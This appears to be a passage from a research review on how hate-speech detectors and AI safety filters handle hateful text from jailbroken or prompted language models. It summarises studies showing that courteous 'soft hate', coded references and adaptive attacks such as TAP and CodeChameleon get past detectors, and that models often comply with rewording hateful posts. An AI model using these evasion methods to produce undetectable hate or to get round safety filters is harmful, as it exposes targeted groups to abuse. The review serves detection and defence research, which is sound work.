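Neither study sorted its hateful texts into explicit and implied, so the evidence about what the jailbreaks produced is indirect. Shen and colleagues print one hateful text from each of their six models. Each text names a group and openly insults it, and three also contain profanity. But the researchers picked these examples and don't say which came from jailbroken requests.

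### What detectors respond to

To find out which words most influence a detector's decision, Shen and colleagues took 1,000 random texts from their dataset and replaced each word in turn with a placeholder. They treated a word as more important if replacing it changed the detector's score more. They also measured how much the score could change with other words in its place, and combined the two results. They then ranked all the words that appeared at least 20 times, separately for Perspective, text-moderation and TweetHate.

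The fifteen most influential words for each detector are mostly names of groups and words of contempt. Ten of text-moderation's fifteen words refer to groups, including "lesbian", "whites", "asians" and "atheists". Only six of Perspective's do, and its list also includes "inferior", "burden", "waste" and "criminals".

None of the 45 entries is a swear word, even though most of the hateful texts in the dataset came from personas told to swear. The method may explain this. If a text contains six swear words, replacing one leaves five, and the score may hardly change. A text may name its target only once or twice, so removing the name can change the score more. The lists therefore don't show that detectors ignore swearing.

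Detectors that rely on group names raise false alarms, because friendly texts name groups too. Perspective's macro-F1 on model output ranged from 0.667 for texts about gay people to 0.933 for texts about Christians. Part of that gap may come from the base rate, since 38% of the texts about gay people were hateful, compared with 61% of those about Christians. In the replication, Becker and colleagues found that false alarms made all but one of the detectors do badly on texts about gay people. One of the wrongly flagged texts calls gay people awesome, and its narrator is glad to be gay. The researchers suspect that their choice of thresholds caused the problem, because it did not appear in the original results.

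Commercial services have the same weakness. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five services, two from Google and one each from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. The services frequently relied on group names such as "black" to predict hate. All five missed too much implied hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, and flagged too many harmless posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

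### Swearing without hate, and hate without swearing

In *Profanity as a cue* (March 2026), Ye, Song and colleagues directly tested how profanity affects hate detection. They divided HateCheck's English test cases into four groups, based on whether each case was hateful and whether it contained profanity. They ran Perspective, four general-purpose open-weight models and Llama Guard 3, a moderation model from Meta, on all four groups. The systems did consistently worse on hateful cases without profanity and harmless cases with it.

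The researchers then changed the swearing and left the rest of each sentence alone:

- When they masked the swear words in profane hateful sentences, every system missed more of the hate, and Perspective's results fell the most.
- When they masked the swear words in profane harmless sentences, most of the false alarms disappeared.
- When they added a swear word to clean harmless sentences, false alarms rose sharply, and the larger models tended to be affected more.
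- When they added a swear word to clean hateful sentences, the language models' results hardly changed.

Llama Guard 3 was the least sensitive to these changes, perhaps because Meta trained it specifically for moderation. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that masking can also remove some of the hate from a sentence, so some of the extra misses may not be mistakes.

These results suggest that jailbreaking a model into swearing will cause many more false alarms but won't necessarily make the hate easier to catch. Yet text-moderation's recall and false-alarm rate both seem to have risen on jailbroken output. Either this detector relies on swearing more than the models Ye and colleagues tested, or the jailbroken hate was also more hostile in content. Both could be true, since the personas were told to be insulting as well as profane.

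Converting Shen and colleagues' percentages into counts shows how closely the false alarms on GPT-4's texts fit the pattern.

| Harmless texts from | Total | With profanity | Wrongly flagged by Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 422 | about 72 | about 78 |
| GPT-4 | 726 | about 385 | about 390 |

The simplest explanation is that Perspective flagged nearly all the harmless texts that contained profanity and few of those without it, but the totals can't prove that the flagged texts were the profane ones.

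Shen and colleagues also attribute the weak results on GPT-4 to its writing, which is less natural and harder to read. It scores 12.4 on an index that estimates the US school grade needed to follow a text, versus 10.0 for GPT-3.5. Its average perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, is 46.8, versus 37.5. But these averages include GPT-4's hateful texts, and Perspective seems to have caught almost all of those, so the unusual style can't have made it miss much hate.

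When someone asks a swearing persona to insult Ruritanians, the reply contains the group's name, contempt and profanity, all of which raise a detector's score. A reply that praises Ruritanians still contains the name and the profanity, and some detectors flag it as hateful for those alone.

### Four hard cases

The following made-up texts separate what a text means from the words that detectors react to.

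| Case | Example | Hateful? | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profane praise | A delighted customer swears in every sentence about how well Ruritanians cook. | No | False alarm |
| Courteous argument for exclusion | "A town has a duty to protect its children. Ruritanian families have moved into the very streets where parents no longer feel safe." | Yes, by implication | Miss |
| Coded reference | The same argument about "families from across the river", in a town where everyone knows who lives there. | Yes, by implication | Miss |
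| Quotation in order to rebut it | "My uncle says Ruritanians are scum. He has never met one, and he is wrong." | No | False alarm |

In one HateBench sample, GPT-4 complimented women on their multitasking, using a swear word in each sentence. The human labelers called it harmless, but text-moderation flagged it.

Hartmann and colleagues found that the commercial services flagged too much counter-speech, which is speech that challenges hate, such as quoting a hateful statement to rebut it. The services also flagged too many reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of a group use among themselves. People who quote hate to rebut it or use reclaimed slurs are repeating hostile words without being hostile.

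The courteous argument contains no insult. Each sentence could appear in a sincere letter to a newspaper, and the reader has to infer the conclusion that Ruritanians should leave. The coded version also omits the group's name, so it contains almost nothing a word-based detector could flag. Hartmann and colleagues quote a real example, which ties people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin without naming a race.

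Moving the threshold can't fix all four errors, because two are misses and two are false alarms.

### Asking for hate that detectors would not notice

Shen and colleagues tested whether users can get a model to write text that avoids detection just by asking. They sent GPT-3.5 two new sets of requests and labeled 100 of the replies. In one set, they asked for something harmful about a group that hate speech detectors would miss. In the other, they asked the model to play a racist and give its impressions of the group. Each set also had a friendly version meant to produce harmless texts.

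The published scores are consistent with 22 of 43 texts being hateful for the requests to avoid detection, and 30 of 44 for the role-play. The 13 replies not included in these totals were probably refusals.

| Detector | Caught when asked to avoid detection | Caught when asked to play a racist |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 14 of 22 (63.6%) | 25 of 30 (83.3%) |
| text-moderation | 20 of 22 (90.9%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
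| Detoxify (Original) | 12 of 22 (54.5%) | 25 of 30 (83.3%) |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 17 of 22 (77.3%) | 29 of 30 (96.7%) |
| LFTW | 17 of 22 (77.3%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| TweetHate | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| HSBERT | 19 of 22 (86.4%) | 29 of 30 (96.7%) |
| BERT-HateXplain | 16 of 22 (72.7%) | 24 of 30 (80.0%) |

With only 22 texts, each recall figure is very uncertain. The 95% interval is 35% to 73% for Detoxify (Original) and 43% to 80% for Perspective. Both intervals lie below the detector's recall on the full dataset (86% and 87%), so these drops are probably real. The interval is 72% to 97% for text-moderation and 78% to 99% for TweetHate. Both include the detector's usual recall, so there is no sign that the request helped the hate get past either detector, though a moderate drop for text-moderation could easily have gone unnoticed.

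All eight detectors caught a larger share of the hate from the role-play. They were tested on the same few texts, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would be. Still, it suggests that a hostile persona makes a model's hate blatant even without an instruction to swear.

The test may understate what a model can do. The request told GPT-3.5 what to achieve but not how, and the model could not test its drafts against a detector. The study also relied on labelers to recognize the hate, so if a reply was subtle enough to get past them, it was counted as harmless, and a detector that let it through was scored as correct.

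### Hate in the form of an argument

Detectors do far worse in a much larger test. In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) study soft hate, their term for text that sounds reasonable but leads the reader toward blaming or excluding a group. They started from 265,959 social media posts in existing datasets and kept 16,426 clearly hateful ones. They then had DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, turn the position behind each post into an argument that pairs a widely shared value with a claim about the group and leaves the hostile conclusion unstated.

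The researchers ranked the arguments, had annotators check them, and kept 4,745, covering 28 groups. They then made two more versions of each. One replaces the group's name with a coded reference. The other is an insinuating social media post, often with a disclaimer such as "I'm not against anyone's personal beliefs".

Su and colleagues ran twelve systems (three older classifiers, six general-purpose language models and three safety models) on the original posts and all three rewritten versions. They did not test Perspective or omni-moderation. The table gives the share of texts that the systems flagged, and the share that human readers accepted as valid soft hate in a sample of 500 per version.

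| Version | Average of 12 systems | GPT-5-mini | Llama Guard 3 (1B) | Valid according to readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original post | 76.8% | 91.6% | 71.2% | not tested |
| Argument that names the group | 43.5% | 70.4% | 16.5% | 85% |
| Argument with a coded reference | 32.9% | 49.4% | 5.2% | 76% |
| Insinuating post | 21.2% | 49.8% | 0.6% | 64% |

The way the researchers selected texts exaggerates the drop. They kept an original post only if at least eight of eleven detectors flagged it. At least five of those eleven detectors were also among the twelve systems tested. When generating the arguments, they discarded candidates that two other classifiers flagged as hate. This selection made the original posts easier to detect than typical hate and the rewritten versions harder.

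Some of the apparent misses may also be correct, since readers did not accept 36% of the insinuating posts as soft hate. But this can't explain the whole drop. Even on the generous assumption that every flag fell on a text readers would accept, average recall on the valid texts would still fall from 51% for the arguments that name the group (43.5 / 0.85) to 43% for those with a coded reference and 33% for the insinuating posts.

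A low detection rate could mean that the systems rarely flag anything. To check this, Su and colleagues built harmless arguments in the same way, starting from positions such as welcoming a group. On a mix of harmless and hateful arguments, GPT-5-mini was right 72.6% of the time, compared with 95.1% on HateCheck. GPT-OSS was right 55.1% of the time, compared with 92.8% on HateCheck. The majority verdict of human readers matched the intended label in 85.7% of cases, more often than either model did.

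Qwen3Guard, one of the safety models, flagged only 27.7% of the arguments that named the group but 70.8% of those that used a coded reference. Su and colleagues interpret this as sensitivity to coded references. The model might instead flag vague talk about unnamed people, hateful or not. The main test can't rule this out because it contained no harmless texts.

#### Whether soft hate is still hate

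One published example starts from a post about setting fire to a woman's headscarf. The rewrite replaces the threat with an argument that public institutions often ban clothing they associate with a religious ideology, and that authorities in secular states have rejected Muslim women's headscarves. The result resembles one side of a familiar political debate, so a platform that removed such texts would also remove many sincere contributions to that debate.

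The choice of groups raises a similar problem. The benchmark includes hostility toward "elites". DeepSeek-V3.1 flagged none of the soft arguments against them, and GPT-5-mini flagged only 20%, compared with 84.7% of the arguments against gay and lesbian people. Elites are not obviously an identity group under the United Nations definition, which the HateBench studies use, so by that definition the models may have been right not to flag some of the arguments against them.

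#### Why the models miss it

Su and colleagues also investigated why the models fail by giving three of them the unstated premise of each argument along with the text. With the premise, Qwen3-4B, a small language model, detected 92.4% of the insinuating posts, up from 23.0%. The researchers conclude that the models can recognize hostility but fail to infer the missing premise. However, a typical premise, that the group harms the community, is openly hostile. Adding it turns implied hate into explicit hate, so part of the improvement is to be expected.

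These results also make the replication less reliable on implied hate. GPT-5-mini, which labeled most of the replication's texts, missed 30% to 51% of the soft hate here. If jailbroken models wrote similar texts, GPT-5-mini probably labeled many of them harmless, although its instructions differed between the two studies, so its error rate may differ too. The original study is less exposed to this problem because people labeled its texts.

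### Earlier work on implied hate

Researchers were getting language models to produce implied hate before the HateBench studies. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to generate 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half of them meant to be toxic and half harmless. The model was given example sentences and wrote more of the same kind. Of the statements, 98.2% contain no profanity or slurs. In a sample of 792, most annotators thought a human had written 90.5% of the statements.

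Existing classifiers did poorly on ToxiGen, and training on it helped. HateBERT, an open-source classifier, had an AUC of 0.57 on the human-checked statements. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. After training on ToxiGen, HateBERT reached 0.96. It improved less on three datasets of human-written text: from 0.60 to 0.71, from 0.60 to 0.67, and from 0.47 to 0.66.

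A year later, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 for replies that implied something toxic without using toxic words. Human annotators judged 57% of the replies toxic. The table gives the share of toxic texts that each classifier missed, with a dataset of explicitly toxic Twitter posts for comparison.

| Classifier | Missed, explicit posts from Twitter | Missed, GPT-3.5's implied toxicity |
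|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 14.1% | 96.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 73.2% | 96.7% |
| Classifier trained on ToxiGen | 14.4% | 75.1% |
| Davinci003, a language model used as a classifier | 6.2% | 58.5% |

Subtlety greatly affected Perspective's results. OpenAI's classifier missed most of the explicit posts too, so subtlety explains only part of its result. It probably missed them because the Twitter posts were offensive but not necessarily hateful, and OpenAI's categories don't cover all rudeness.

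Wen and colleagues measured toxicity in general, and some of their examples are not hate speech. In one, the model defends child labor during the Industrial Revolution, which is callous but doesn't attack anyone's identity. This may help explain why Perspective missed 97% of GPT-3.5's implied toxicity in their study but only 36% of the hateful texts that Shen and colleagues got from the same model. Shen and colleagues' requests always named a group, and group names tend to raise detectors' scores. Wen and colleagues also gave the model more guidance on style.

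The classifier trained on ToxiGen still missed three quarters of GPT-3.5's implied toxicity, so a classifier trained to catch one kind of implied hostility may still miss another. Wen and colleagues found that further training on their own examples helped, as Hartvigsen and colleagues had found with theirs. SoftHateBench shows that even much more capable models still had this problem in 2026.

### Whether implied hate needs a jailbreak

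None of these studies of implied hate used a conventional jailbreak. GPT-3 continued a list of examples, and GPT-3.5 followed Wen and colleagues' instructions. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 89% of direct requests for hateful content but only 44% of requests to reword existing hateful posts in softer terms. It refused none of the requests used to produce SoftHateBench. Models trained to refuse, like detectors, seem to respond mainly to open hostility.

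Someone who wants hateful text that gets past a detector therefore has little reason to use a jailbreak like those in HateBench. The swearing persona makes the hate more obvious, while a model asked for a polite argument may not refuse and may write something the detector misses.

Jailbreaks might also make the writing worse, but the evidence is thin. Becker and colleagues don't report whether the smaller models' nonsensical replies were more common under the jailbreaks, and the original study's readability and perplexity scores combine plain and jailbroken output.

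There is better evidence that making a text harder to detect can weaken the hate in it. Hartvigsen and colleagues steered GPT-3 toward statements that HateBERT would classify as harmless. HateBERT misclassified 26.4% of these statements, compared with 16.8% of those generated without steering. But when GPT-3 was prompted with toxic examples, annotators rated the steered statements less toxic on average, at 2.97 out of 5 compared with 3.75 for the unsteered ones. Becker and colleagues also found that editing a finished text to avoid detection sometimes left it no longer hateful, or no longer about the same group.

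A jailbreak could still matter for a model that also refuses requests for implied hate. If it left the model's tone unchanged, it could produce the kind of text that detectors miss, but neither HateBench study tested such a jailbreak. The replication's zeros for GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS don't settle the matter, because Becker and colleagues never asked these models for a courteous argument against a group.

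## Whether the misses survive in deployed systems

A service that screens both prompts and replies would probably miss less jailbroken hate than tests of finished texts suggest, because a jailbreak prompt is often easier to recognize than the hate it produces. But two recent studies that together tested dozens of filters do not report how often the filters catch hateful replies. Screening prompts also does not help when someone runs a model on their own computer and posts its output on a social network.

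### What each stage receives

Suppose someone uses a role-play jailbreak to ask a chatbot to insult Ruritanians, then posts the reply online. Four systems might stop the text, each using different information.

| Stage | What it receives | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The user's message, including the jailbreak | The reply |
| The model, which may refuse | The conversation and the service's own instructions | What the user will do with the reply |
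| Output filter | The reply and, in some services, the request | What the user will do with the reply |
| Platform's detector | The post, its account and any complaints from users | The request, the jailbreak and usually the name of the model |

The HateBench studies gave their detectors only the reply, so their results apply best to a platform's detector or a simple output filter.

An input filter can block a jailbreak without predicting what the model would write. Role-play jailbreaks often instruct the model at length to play a character with no rules, and people rarely write such prompts by accident. The filter can catch the prompt even if the reply would be a polite paragraph about why Ruritanian families should live elsewhere, which many detectors would pass.

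Developers train guard models to screen chatbot traffic, and some of these models check for the jailbreak itself. The one in *GLiGuard* (2026) rates a prompt unsafe whenever it detects a jailbreak strategy, even if it would otherwise have rated the prompt safe. Stream Qwen3Guard has a separate label for jailbreaks, according to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), and can check a reply while the chatbot is still writing it.

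A rule against all jailbreaks also blocks harmless requests, although in HateBench some of these drew hateful replies too.

### Two filters in a row

Suppose the input filter, used alone, would miss 10% of the requests that lead to hateful text, and the output filter, used alone, would miss 20% of the hateful texts. If the two filters' errors are independent, 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of the hateful texts get past both. If the output filter misses every text whose request got past the input filter, 10% get through and the output filter adds nothing. If the filters never miss the same case, none get through.

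For any two miss rates m₁ and m₂, the share that passes both filters lies between these limits:

max(0, m₁ + m₂ − 1) ≤ share passing both ≤ min(m₁, m₂).

False alarms accumulate as well. If each filter wrongly stops 5% of harmless exchanges, the pair stops between 5% and 10% of them.

A prompt filter and an output filter are likely to miss the same content when they look for the same thing. If both respond mainly to insults, a polite request for a politely worded hateful argument may pass both. Pairing a filter that recognizes jailbreaks with one that recognizes hate may work better, because the two have less in common.

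### Ten attacks against six filters

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested filters at both stages. They merged five existing sets of harmful requests, removed near-duplicates and kept 417 in ten categories. They paired each request with a harmless one on the same topic. They used ten jailbreak methods against seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and five small open-weight models. GPT-4 judged whether each attack succeeded.

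The six filters were omni-moderation, Meta's Llama Guard and PromptGuard, two research systems called InjecGuard and GradSafe, and o3, a general reasoning model from OpenAI. The table gives omni-moderation's results for four of the attacks on Mistral-7B, one of the open-weight models. The last column is calculated from the two detection rates.

| Attack | Succeeded without a filter | Prompts flagged | Replies flagged | Passed both checks | Would pass both if errors were independent |
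|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 98% | 71% | 34% | 28% | 19% |
| Adaptive | 99% | 100% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| ReNeLLM | 85% | 34% | 59% | 25% | 27% |
| CodeChameleon | 42% | 3% | 36% | 64% | 62% |

In TAP, one language model drafts and refines prompts until one works. Omni-moderation flagged twice as many of these prompts as of the replies they produced. Checking the replies as well as the prompts reduced the share of cases that got past moderation only from 29% to 28%.

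CodeChameleon disguises the request as a programming task. Nearly all of its prompts passed the input filter, and the output filter made almost all of the detections. A service that screens only inputs would therefore have little protection against this attack. But screening only outputs would miss most of the harmful replies from TAP.

The pass rates cover all 417 requests, including those where the jailbreak failed and the reply may have contained nothing harmful. When attacks on Mistral-7B succeeded, omni-moderation flagged about 35% of the replies produced with TAP, 65% with ReNeLLM and 69% with CodeChameleon.

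Some of the published figures can't be right. For one attack on GPT-4 Turbo, omni-moderation flagged 57% of the prompts, so at most 43% could have passed both checks, but the paper reports that 50% did. The four rows above are at least internally consistent.

The results for Crescendo, an attack that leads a model toward a harmful reply over several innocuous-looking messages, are also doubtful. Crescendo succeeded against GPT-4o 43% of the time, but omni-moderation flagged only 10% of the replies, so it caught at most 23% of the successful ones. Yet Xin and colleagues write that the final harmful output remains detectable. Omni-moderation flagged 76% of the inputs, compared with 77% of harmful requests without any jailbreak. For each of the other five filters, these two rates are also within one percentage point of each other. This suggests that the filters received the original harmful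 request instead of the innocuous-looking messages that Crescendo sends.

#### Whether one filter in six is enough

Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every attack can be detected by at least one of six filters, so earlier studies may have overestimated the danger of jailbreaks in practice. But a service may not run the filter that detects a given attack. Depending on the attack and the model, Omni-moderation let through 0% to 81% of cases, and Llama Guard 0% to 48%.

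One of the six also caught attacks by flagging everything. The table gives each filter's results on requests without a jailbreak.

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| omni-moderation | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 46% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 98% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |

The conclusion holds without PromptGuard, because o3 let through no more than 9% of cases in any test. But o3 took about seven seconds and cost about a cent per case, and it flagged one in seven harmless requests. A service that ran all the filters except PromptGuard, and blocked anything that any of them flagged, would block between 14% and 43% of harmless requests.

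The study doesn't report detection rates for hate. Its closest category, harassment and discrimination, accounts for about a tenth of the false alarms. One filter flagged a harmless request for a poem about the Holocaust and the Nazi party.

#### Attackers who can test the filter

Most of these attacks did not account for the filter. In a smaller experiment, Xin and colleagues changed TAP to keep trying until it got a harmful reply that passed omni-moderation. Its success rate with the filter in place rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% without it. It needed an average of 3.4 rounds instead of 2.0.

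Xin and colleagues stress that even this attack did worse with a filter than without one, and that the filter made jailbreaking take more rounds. But an automated attack can easily run an extra round or two. The result is most relevant to filters that attackers can query freely, such as omni-moderation, which any developer can use. A service with a private filter that suspends accounts after repeated flags would probably be harder to beat.

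### Detection, false alarms and cost

Xin and colleagues measured false alarms only on plain requests, so their results don't show how often a filter blocks a harmless request inside a jailbreak. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested this in a comparison of 33 filters from 17 developers, and also recorded how long each filter took and what it cost.

Dedicated jailbreak detectors often flagged harmless requests just because they were inside a jailbreak. Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, flagged 95.3% of the harmful requests inside jailbreaks but also 81.9% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.2, given a short instruction to classify prompts as harmful or not, flagged 90.5% of the harmful requests and 15.9% of the harmless ones. It took about six times as long as Lakera Guard and cost about a dollar per thousand prompts.

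Newer general models mostly raised fewer false alarms but did not catch more attacks. GPT-5.4, for example, flagged 12.5% of the harmless requests and 86.4% of the harmful ones, a smaller share of each than GPT-5.2 did.

On plain requests, specialized guard models did as well as the best general models and were typically about five times faster. Qwen3Guard flagged 94.9% of the harmful requests and none of the 300 harmless ones. At the measured prices, screening a million such messages would cost about $490 with GPT-5.2 and $129 with Qwen3Guard, or about $4 if Qwen3Guard processed many messages at once. Omni-moderation is free, but it flagged only 74.1% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones.

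False-alarm rates would probably be higher than these in hate detection. Waibl and colleagues chose only unambiguously harmless requests, so their set would not include borderline cases such as a positive restaurant review full of swearing.

#### The HateBench jailbreaks at the input

One set in BELLS-O contains 1,364 jailbreak prompts from *Do Anything Now*, the study that supplied both of HateBench's jailbreaks. Lakera Guard flagged 97.5% of these prompts, the larger version of Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 flagged 93.1%, and GPT-5.2 flagged 84.2%. An input filter like these would therefore probably recognize at least one of the two HateBench jailbreaks, and quite possibly both.

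An input filter could reverse the comparison between plain and jailbroken requests. When only text-moderation checked the replies, both kinds of request in the original study yielded about 3.5 undetected hateful texts per 100. A filter that recognized both jailbreaks would bring the figure close to zero for jailbroken requests, but it would stay at 3.4 for plain requests unless the filter also recognized hostile requests without a jailbreak.

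HateBench used each of its two jailbreaks thousands of times, so the result would depend on whether the filter recognized those two prompts, which an average over 1,364 prompts can't tell us. A newer jailbreak might also look less suspicious, and if it is unlike anything the filter has processed, every request using it could get through.

### How well current filters recognize hate

Waibl and colleagues included 100 hateful messages in their test of plain inputs. On average, 24 filters flagged 73.3% of them. Only one of the eleven categories, a mixture of plagiarism, academic cheating and spam, had a lower average. The table gives the results for a range of filters, with false-alarm rates measured on the 300 harmless messages.

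| Filter | Hateful messages flagged | 95% interval | False alarms | Seconds per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 91.0% | 84% to 95% | 1.7% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85.0% | 77% to 91% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
| omni-moderation | 76.0% | 67% to 83% | 2.3% | 0.34 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 71.2% | 61% to 79% | 0.0% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.4% | 54% to 73% | 0.3% | 1.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.0% | 53% to 72% | 0.0% | not measured |
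| Llama Guard 4 | 42.2% | 33% to 52% | 2.0% | 0.29 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 3.0% | 1% to 8% | 0.0% | 0.03 |

The ranking depends partly on the models' settings and instructions. Qwen3Guard can label a text safe, unsafe or controversial, and Waibl and colleagues counted controversial texts as harmful. Counting them as not harmful would have lowered its detection rate across all categories from 94.9% to 82.3%. The general models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were given no definition of hate. With longer instructions, Claude's accuracy across all categories rose by ten points.

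Instructions matter even more for gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight OpenAI model that applies whatever written policy it is given. *AprielGuard* (2025) notes that gpt-oss-safeguard has no default policy, so two services could use the same model and get very different recall on hate.

BELLS-O does not include Perspective among its filters. Perspective is about to shut down, so its HateBench results are for a detector that will soon be unavailable.

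#### Hateful replies

The messages in this test came from users, and most were statements, such as a claim that people in wheelchairs are pretending to be disabled. Waibl and colleagues left hate out of their test of model replies because, they argue, a model's reply to such a statement tends to agree with it without adding new harmful information.

That argument works better for weapons than for hate, because a reply that agrees that disabled people are frauds is itself hateful. Waibl and colleagues also left hate out of the jailbreak sets they built, because the hateful statements were not clear requests. Neither BELLS-O nor the study by Xin and colleagues therefore reports recall for jailbroken hate. The closest figure for a current filter still comes from the HateBench replication, where omni-moderation caught 85% to 100% of the jailbroken hate, according to labels that came mostly from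 another OpenAI model.

*SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, does include hateful replies, although only 42 of them, and it does not separate jailbroken replies from ordinary ones. Three guard models gave very different results:

- Qwen3Guard caught 38 of the 42.
- PolyGuard caught seven.
- Llama Guard 4 caught two.

Qwen3Guard had high recall, but its published accuracy implies that it also flagged about 22 of the 78 harmless replies in the same category (28%).

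A majority vote of the three models caught only eight of the hateful replies, because the two weaker models outvoted Qwen3Guard. Blocking every reply that any of the three flagged would have caught at least 38. Adding filters can therefore lower recall, depending on how a service combines their outputs. The results may also be worse than they would be in English, because guard models often have less training data in other languages.

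### Machine-written hate on social platforms

Someone who generates hateful text on their own computer avoids the first three stages, or at least any that a company controls. The platform's detector then has to recognize the post as hateful without access to the request that produced it. If the user has edited the text or turned it into a video, the detector may not receive the model's original text.

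The best recent evidence from platforms concerns antisemitism. CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026) examines 307 posts from January 2025 to February 2026 on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. CyberWell, a nonprofit that monitors antisemitism online, found the posts with keyword searches and AI tools, and its analysts confirmed that each was antisemitic and made with AI.

The platforms eventually removed 63.5% of the posts. TikTok removed 88.2%, Meta 67%, YouTube 28.1% and X 20%. The posts had more than 30 million views in total. CyberWell notes that violent posts often reached large audiences before the platforms acted.

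About a third of the posts praised, justified or called for violence against Jews. The platforms removed 87.3% of these, but only about 52% of the others (calculated from the totals). The posts that stayed up were typically implicit, using coded language, humor, stereotypes or a label such as "satire". This fits the laboratory evidence that detectors have more trouble with implied hate, although platforms may also have left some of these posts up because their rules allowed them.

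There is little evidence that the platforms were worse at removing AI-generated posts. They removed 63.5% of the AI-generated antisemitic posts, compared with 52.53% of antisemitic posts in CyberWell's wider data for 2025. CyberWell warns against reading much into the difference, because the AI-generated set contained more violent posts and far fewer from X, which removes the least.

A removal rate also doesn't measure a detector's recall, because users and human reviewers may have prompted many of the removals. CyberWell reports posts to Meta, TikTok and YouTube as a trusted partner, and it asked the platforms to remove one AI-generated song that accounts for a significant share of the set, so its own monitoring may have led to some removals. The set also leaves out posts that neither CyberWell's searches nor its analysts recognized as antisemitic or AI-generated.

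Most of the posts were videos, images or songs, so they are weak evidence about text classifiers. They are even weaker evidence about jailbreaks. Labels, captions and watermarks helped the analysts establish that a post came from an AI tool, and sometimes which one, but not what the user typed. Some of the posts may not have needed a jailbreak, since a cartoon of a man chasing coins can repeat an old stereotype about Jews even if the prompt contained no insult. The companies that run the tools could check by comparing such posts with their prompt records, but outside researchers usually can't see those records.
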